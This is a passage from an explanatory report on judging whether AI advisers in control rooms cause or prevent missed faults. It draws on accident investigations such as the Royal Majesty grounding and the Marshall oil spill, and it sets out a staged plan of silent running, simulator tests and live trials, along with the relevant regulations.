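|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear readings | 60 | 2 | 31 | 94% to 100% |
| Faint readings | 20 | 14 | 17 | 18% to 35% |
| All | 80 | 16 | 48 | 67% to 77% |

Operators would catch only six of the faint faults without advice, so the advice can have caused at most six of the 17 misses. The upper limit for all 80 faults therefore falls from 100% to 77%. The table is even more useful for judging a particular accident. The advice almost certainly caused the miss if the fault was clear, but the operator would probably have missed a faint fault anyway. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how knowing some of the causal connections can narrow such limits further.

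Replaying the accident would give an even closer comparison. An investigator could give other operators the same readings at the same speed, along with the same other work, and show the recommendation to a random half of them. If 60% of those who saw it missed the fault and only 5% of the others did, the probability of necessity would be at least 92%. The operators must not know the event ended in an accident. All 23 other operators in the invented room would have heard about it, so the investigator would probably have to recruit from another company.

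The operator's actions may be more informative than any of these rates. An operator who had started calling a crew, then cancelled the call seconds after the recommendation appeared, had very probably been about to act.

The two-thirds probability applies only to the missed fault, not to the rupture that followed. If a crew could have saved only one pipe in four, the probability that the rupture would not have happened without the advice is one-sixth, assuming that the advice caused the same share of misses among the pipes a crew could have saved. If a supervisor would have dismissed the event whatever the operator decided, the advice was not necessary for the accident, although it may still explain what the operator did. Tian and Pearl accept that their measure is too crude for accidents with several stages, where an investigator has to examine each step.

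### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The trouble seems to have started with a loose wire in the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver, according to The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding*. The autopilot steered by the GPS position, and the officers plotted it on their chart every hour.

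The displayed position was plainly wrong, and there is good evidence that the officers followed it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes how the chief officer looked for a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He saw a radar target at about the time and place the GPS had led him to expect and took it for the buoy, although glare prevented him from confirming this by eye. Later, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several red ones, and the second officer took no action.

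Nobody can repeat the voyage without the wrong position, but the ship's backup system, Loran-C, suggests what would have happened. Loran-C worked out the ship's position from radio stations on land, and the navigator had found it working properly before leaving Bermuda. Without a GPS position, the officers would presumably have used Loran-C and had hours to correct their course. The wrong position was therefore probably necessary for the grounding. It is less clear how much of its effect came through the officers' judgement, because the autopilot also steered by it.

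The evidence about checking is weaker. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with an error of 17 miles at 22:25, unless Loran-C was also wrong or most of the error arose in the last few hours. An automatic log of both positions would have been more reliable than his memory.

### The Marshall pipeline

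In the Marshall oil spill, operators dismissed a computer's correct alarms rather than trusting it too much. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) records that leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering a pipeline with the oil leaving it, raised a severe alarm within five minutes of the rupture. An analyst responsible for judging such alarms attributed it to column separation. When the alarms returned during a restart the next morning, another analyst gave the same explanation and called them false. The on-call supervisor accepted this and approved a second restart.

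The wrong advice therefore came from people. The software was unreliable during column separation and was using incorrect pressure readings because of a closed valve, so the analyst on duty that morning had some reason to doubt it. But the operators had more direct evidence of a leak, including almost no pressure downstream of Marshall however much oil they pumped.

The analysts' advice could not have caused the rupture, because the rupture came first. The advice may have caused much of the spill, because 81% of the oil escaped during the two restarts. Colleagues' reactions to the same data support this. An operator at the terminal receiving the oil suspected a leak and expressed disbelief at the second restart. The pipeline's own operator wondered aloud during the first restart whether it was leaking. On the next shift, a new operator reviewed the records, noticed the large pressure drop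 and immediately told the shift lead.

There is a stronger case that the advice caused the second restart than the first, which was already scheduled. The staff on duty for the first restart began pumping before they saw any leak alarms, and the shift lead said nobody had told him about the alarm the evening before. Staff were used to breaking a rule that limited them to ten minutes of pumping while an alarm remained unexplained, so they might have carried on for a while whatever the analyst said.

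### Hindsight

Signs of a leak look much more obvious to someone who knows that the pipe burst. Debbie Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, said Enbridge's response reminded her of the Keystone Kops, the bungling policemen of silent films, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012). Her agency's report is less harsh, calling it "natural" for staff to have assumed column separation, because ruptures were so rare and leak alarms so common when pipelines started up or shut down. But it also notes that such alarms were rare on this line, and that the ground around Marshall was too flat to make column separation likely. Staff could have looked up both facts at the time, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight.

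An investigator can test how clear the signs were by mixing a recording of the accident with recordings of similar events that proved harmless, then asking the operator's colleagues to respond to each. If they catch the fault only by also acting on half of the harmless events, the operator's mistake was easier to make than it now appears. Establishing the facts before judging them also helps. NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), a separate factual report on the Marshall control room, is dated three months before the agency adopted its conclusions.

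### Blame and the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that after an accident involving automation, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. In her comparison, the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators turned off emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

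She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled, and American news reports focused on their mistakes. But when the nose was very high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. An investigator who knew only that the aircraft had a working stall warning would miss how misleading that warning was.

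Elish's argument fits early press coverage better than it fits the official inquiries into the two accidents above. The NTSB blamed the Royal Majesty's officers for relying too much on automation, but it also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. After the Marshall accident, federal regulators proposed a record $3.7 million fine against the company, and the Oil & Gas Journal article *NTSB* covered the findings under the heading "Organizational accident". Elish could reply that the public forms its opinion before such reports appear, and that the official inquiry into Three Mile Island also stressed human failures.

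Elish's examples do not show how often operators take the blame unfairly, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because they could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

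An operator with limited control can still be at fault for some of what they do. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. The second officer of the Royal Majesty could have investigated the lights his lookouts reported.

The probability of necessity is not a measure of how to divide the blame. A miss may require both a wrong recommendation and an operator who does not check the readings, so removing either would have prevented it. If wrong advice caused two-thirds of the misses in the invented control room, the operators may therefore be responsible for more than the other third. To judge an operator, an investigator has to ask whether a competent person with the same screen, workload and authority could reasonably have caught the fault. If most colleagues also miss it when they see the recommendation, disciplining one operator will do little to prevent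 the next accident.

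## Move in stages from silent running to wider use

If a company introduces the adviser in stages, it can learn before an accident happens much of what an accident investigator would want to know. The limits in the last column are for the invented gas-network control room.

| Stage | Question it answers | Data to log | Who decides on the next stage | Result that stops the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
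| Silent running | On which events is the adviser wrong? | Each recommendation, its time and the software version; operators' decisions; true causes, with a sample of dismissed events inspected | Control-room manager, advised by engineers who did not build the adviser | It recommends dismissing more than 15% of any type of fault it is meant to cover |
| Simulator tests | Do working operators catch its errors? | Readings opened, decisions and times, with right advice, wrong advice and none | Training and safety managers | Operators are likely to miss at least as many faults with the advice as without it |
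| Limited live trial | Does the advice reduce missed faults? | Whether the screen showed the advice, the decision and the outcome | A safety committee independent of the project | Misses cross the harm limit, or have not clearly fallen by the end |
| Extension with a comparison group | Does the benefit last, and does it hold elsewhere? | The same, by site and software version | Senior managers, with the safety committee able to halt it | Over a year, misses are no lower with the advice than without it |

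Operators can override individual recommendations, but whoever decides on the next stage needs to see the pattern over months and be able to withdraw the adviser. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must assign such oversight roles explicitly. The vendor and the project manager should supply evidence but not decide, because both have an interest in the launch.

### Silent running

*Silent running* means operating the adviser on live data and recording its advice without showing it to operators. This can reveal faults that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction that needs surgery. On images held back from the original collection, its AUC was 0.90. The team then ran it on new patients for five months without showing clinicians the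 predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged all 523 kidneys, although only 136 were obstructed.

The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUC to 0.85. Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model. They had used these patients to find the problem, so they ran a second silent trial on another 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91. A control room could have the same trouble if a supplier changed how a sensor reports pressure.

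In the invented control room, three months of silent running would include about 200 faults, five of them ruptures. The adviser would recommend dismissing all five. If it caught 90% of ruptures, the chance of missing all five would be about 1 in 100,000, so even this short period would show that operators should not see its advice on large pressure drops.

Someone also has to decide what to do when the hidden adviser flags an event that the operator has dismissed. This would happen about 480 times in the three months, and about 36 of those events would be real faults. Letting gas escape for the sake of clean data would be wrong, so an engineer outside the control room could review these events once the operator's decision is final, and send a crew if the readings justify it. The log would still show what the operator decided alone, though not what would have happened without the engineer.

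Silent running cannot measure deference, because operators do not see the advice. The invented operators would still agree with the adviser on 85.8% of events, which is a useful baseline for later. *TRIAGE*, on AI for medical diagnosis, likewise separates silent deployment, which can detect drift and poor calibration, from studies of how advice changes decisions and outcomes.

A silent run can show a little more on power grids, because engineers can calculate how electricity would have flowed if operators had chosen differently. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes TenneT's advisory tool, which recommends changes to the grid's connections to relieve overloaded lines, on the same day or a day ahead. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), even simple strategies of this kind could reduce congestion by 10–20%. A silent run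 could check that figure by comparing the tool's plans with those the operators chose, but the result would still be an estimate of what the advice makes possible, because the grid benefits only if operators adopt the plans.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a research collaboration called Project CANAIRI is drafting guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

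### Simulator tests with planted errors

Many studies of decision support systems for control rooms don't test them on operators. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, examined 25 studies that dealt with trust, explanations or operators' awareness of the situation, and found that only 11 involved users in design or testing.

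The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own simulator programme. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes one of its experiments, in which 31 people with no experience of nuclear plants responded to a simulated loss of power. Each participant worked through two 45-step scenarios. Software recommended an answer at each step, and the participant approved or rejected it. Six recommendations in each scenario were deliberately wrong, for example that a valve was shut when it was open. The researchers had told participants that the software was highly reliable but not perfect.

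On the 17 steps that involved checking an instrument once, participants were right about 94% of the time, but someone who approved every recommendation would have scored 88%, because 15 of the 17 were correct. At 94%, participants made about one mistake per scenario. If every mistake came from approving a wrong recommendation, they approved nearly half of the wrong ones.

Watkins and colleagues also report that participants depended on the automation in 94% of these steps. But their formula counts correctly rejecting a wrong recommendation as dependence, so the 94% is the accuracy figure again and does not measure deference.

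Participants rated their workload very low, about 17 out of 100, yet they noticed only 58% of the drops on gauges they also had to watch. No group worked without the software, so the software may not have caused them to miss the rest. A company's own test should include such a group, and some events that the software does not cover.

It should also use working operators. Watkins and colleagues found no sign of general over-reliance, but they caution that their participants were new to the system and might trust it more with experience. For data on licensed operators, the NRC uses controlled experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway and a database of training exercises. Experienced operators are harder to compare because they can reach a good result in many ways. In some of its studies, the NRC had a formerly licensed operator on the research team play the senior operator to keep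 the scenarios alike.

A gas company could plant errors in the adviser's recommendations during its regular refresher training. The simulator must have no connection to the live network, and the company should mark the planted recommendations so that nobody uses them to retrain the adviser. Operators should know that some exercises during the year may contain wrong advice, but not which ones. The trainer should explain each planted error on the same day so that nobody takes a false lesson back to work. Managers should not use the results for discipline.

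How much a perfect score proves depends on the number of planted errors. If operators missed 5% of them on average, they would still catch 60 in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A perfect score on 60 is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 planted errors, all caught. The calculation assumes the 60 results are independent, so it is more reliable if all 24 operators faced two or three errors each than if three operators faced 20 each.

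Operators miss some faults even without advice, so a perfect score is unlikely. The useful measure is how many more faults they miss when the advice is wrong. To measure this, half of the operators could receive wrong advice on one simulated fault and no advice on another of similar difficulty, with the conditions swapped for the other half. That gives 24 results per condition. About 20 per condition are enough to distinguish a 60% miss rate from a 20% one, but distinguishing 30% from 20% would take about 290.

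The company can then combine these results with those from silent running. Suppose operators miss 20% of simulated faults with no advice, 10% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. In the invented control room, the adviser is wrong on 60 of the 780 ordinary faults and on all 20 ruptures. Advice would therefore be expected to lower the miss rate from 20% to about 14% for ordinary faults but raise it to 60% for ruptures, so the adviser can go on to a live trial for ordinary faults only.

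These predictions are probably too favourable, because Manzey's second experiment suggests that operators who expect errors are better at catching them. In the invented room, an operator meets about three wrong "dismiss" recommendations a year, while participants in the NRC experiment met six wrong recommendations in a single scenario. The company can reduce the problem by running many exercises, most without planted errors, and by analysing each operator's response to the first planted error separately from responses to later ones.

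A simulator is also the place to test claims about how to display advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a grid operator's control room. It claims that the tool reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance by giving evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is plausible, but the paper cites no measurement of it. In a simulator, TenneT could randomly show operators either the set of options or a single recommendation, plant a bad plan in both, and count how many operators choose it.

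### A limited live trial, planned in advance

The company should settle the plan for the live trial before launch and give a dated copy to somebody outside the project. Otherwise, the company could report whichever result looks best. Even if the advice had no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one appeared significant at the 5% level.

| Evaluation plan | Invented gas-network control room |
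|---|---|
| Comparison | The computer randomly shows or hides the advice on each event. Alarms from the same stretch of pipe within an hour get the same treatment. Operators judge all large pressure drops without advice. |
| Main outcome | The share of real faults on which operators do not act within 30 minutes, including faults that come to light later through inspections or telephone calls |
| Harm limit | Operators miss more faults with the advice than without it, by at least 17 after 225 faults in each group, 24 after 450, or 30 after 675 |
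| Duration | Until each group has 900 faults, which should take about two years and four months |
| Stopping rule | The safety committee hides all advice if misses cross the harm limit. It pauses the trial after any injury or major leak that followed a "dismiss" recommendation. It does not stop early because results look good. |
| Decision at the end | Extend the advice only if operators miss fewer faults with it, by more than chance would explain, and make no more needless visits |

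The plan is large enough to detect a fall in missed faults from 20% to 15%. This is a smaller benefit than the simulator predicted, which allows for operators being less alert to errors in ordinary work.

Each harm limit is about twice the typical difference that chance alone would produce. If the advice made no difference, the three checks together would stop the trial wrongly about one time in 20. But if the advice raised missed faults from 20% to 25%, the check after 225 faults would stop the trial only about 28% of the time. A stricter limit would catch more harm but also stop more useful advisers, so the company has to decide which mistake it would rather make. The committee should examine serious incidents individually instead of waiting for the totals.

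Stopping early for good results is risky because an early lead is often partly luck, and operators may grow less careful as they get used to the advice. Agreement with the adviser, time saved and operators' satisfaction are worth recording, but they should not replace missed faults as the main measure if the result for missed faults is disappointing. *AI as an intervention* argues that evaluations of medical AI should measure safety and the outcomes that matter most, and should justify any other outcomes in relation to these.

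Wang and Baiocchi assume in their trial designs that nobody retrains or updates the algorithm during the trial, but a vendor will probably want to release several updates over two years and four months. The company could run new versions silently until the trial ends. It could instead decide beforehand to test the adviser together with its regular updates, but then the result would apply to the service as a whole and might not hold for the version in use at the end.

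### Extension with a comparison group

If the trial succeeds, the company could show the advice on 90% of ordinary events and keep hiding it on a random 10%. In the invented room, that 10% would include about 78 faults a year. If the advice lowers the share of faults missed by five percentage points, hiding it would cause operators to miss about four more faults a year. With a year of data from one room, the company could measure the effect only to within about nine percentage points, but with five similar rooms it could do so to within about four.

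If operators lost skill while using the advice, it would look more useful than it is. To check for this, the company should repeat the exercises without advice each year and compare the results with those from before the launch. Introducing the advice to other rooms in random order would also allow comparison with operators who have never had it.

### When a result does not carry over

An adviser with the same accuracy can help in one control room and do harm in another. When operators follow half of the advice they disagree with and their errors are independent of the adviser's, their miss rate is midway between their unaided rate and the adviser's. In the invented room, operators miss 20% of faults on their own and the adviser misses 10%, so operators using the adviser miss 15%. More experienced operators at a second site might miss only 8% on their own, but they would miss 9% with the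 same adviser.

Operators at another site may also respond to the advice differently. If only 1% of events there are real faults instead of 2%, the share of "act" recommendations that are correct falls from 27% to 15%, and operators who keep finding nothing may start to ignore them. A site with fewer repair crews may gain less from the same decisions. Before relying on a result from elsewhere, a company should compare the two sites' types of fault, unaided operator miss rates and crew response times, then run the adviser silently on its own network.

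The same site can also change. Repeating the full trial after each change would be impractical, but a smaller test can show whether a full one is necessary.

| Change | What it may affect | Test to run first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Which events the adviser gets wrong | Replay recorded events, then run it silently beside the old version |
| New staffing | Operators' own miss rate and how far they defer | Simulator exercises with planted errors |
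| New alert threshold | The balance between wrong "act" and wrong "dismiss" recommendations | Recalculate past recommendations at the new threshold |
| New sensors or data format | The adviser's accuracy | Silent running |

Changing a threshold can do harm that operators don't notice. Suppose the invented company raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, so the adviser recommends "act" on 80% of faults and 2% of other events, instead of 90% and 5%. Its "act" recommendations are now right 45% of the time instead of 27%, so operators may well think it has improved. But it now misses 20% of faults, the same as operators working alone. If operators still follow half of the advice they disagree with, the whole reduction in missed faults disappears. They do make fewer needless visits, about 2,350 a year instead of 2,940. That may be what the company wanted, but it should know that operators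 will miss more faults as a result.

There are few examples to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations that hospitals assign responsibility for AI tools and plan how to retire them, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, change or withdraw these tools.

### What the rules require

None of the rules and standards below requires a company to show that advice improves outcomes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most relevant to this section. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It also mentions automation bias by name, and says that the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much.

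Awareness is a weak safeguard against automation bias. The students in Manzey's study knew that their adviser could be wrong and had been told to check every diagnosis, yet 43% followed the wrong diagnosis. A provider could meet the requirement with training and an on-screen warning, without measuring how often operators follow errors. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance, but it does not require a comparison with operators who have no advice.

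*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) treats human oversight as a legal requirement for AI in power grids generally. The Act's list of high-risk uses is narrower. It covers safety components used to manage certain infrastructure, including gas and electricity supply. An adviser that helps detect dangerous leaks could well count as a safety component, while a tool that only drafts maintenance reports probably would not.

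The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a revision in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some medical decision-support software from regulation as a device. Among other conditions, health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses signals from a patient monitor does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or when a decision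 is urgent. The agency revised the guidance in 2026. It does not review exempt software before sale. It clears many regulated devices because they are equivalent to existing ones, and showing equivalence does not usually require a trial of patient outcomes.

The NRC reviews nuclear control rooms differently. Watkins and colleagues explain that it checks whether a design helps staff stay vigilant and keeps their workload acceptable. These are conditions for good decisions, but a design could meet them without reducing accidents.

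DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI are standards for reporting medical studies, the first for early tests in live care and the second for randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends following DECIDE-AI when examining automation bias, overrides and unintended effects on work. It also lists what trial reports should specify under CONSORT-AI, including the inputs the system needs, how people interact with it, and how the researchers handled errors and updates. These details help readers judge evidence about outcomes, but CONSORT-AI applies only once somebody has chosen to run a trial. A gas company could use both standards as checklists, although neither was written for control rooms.
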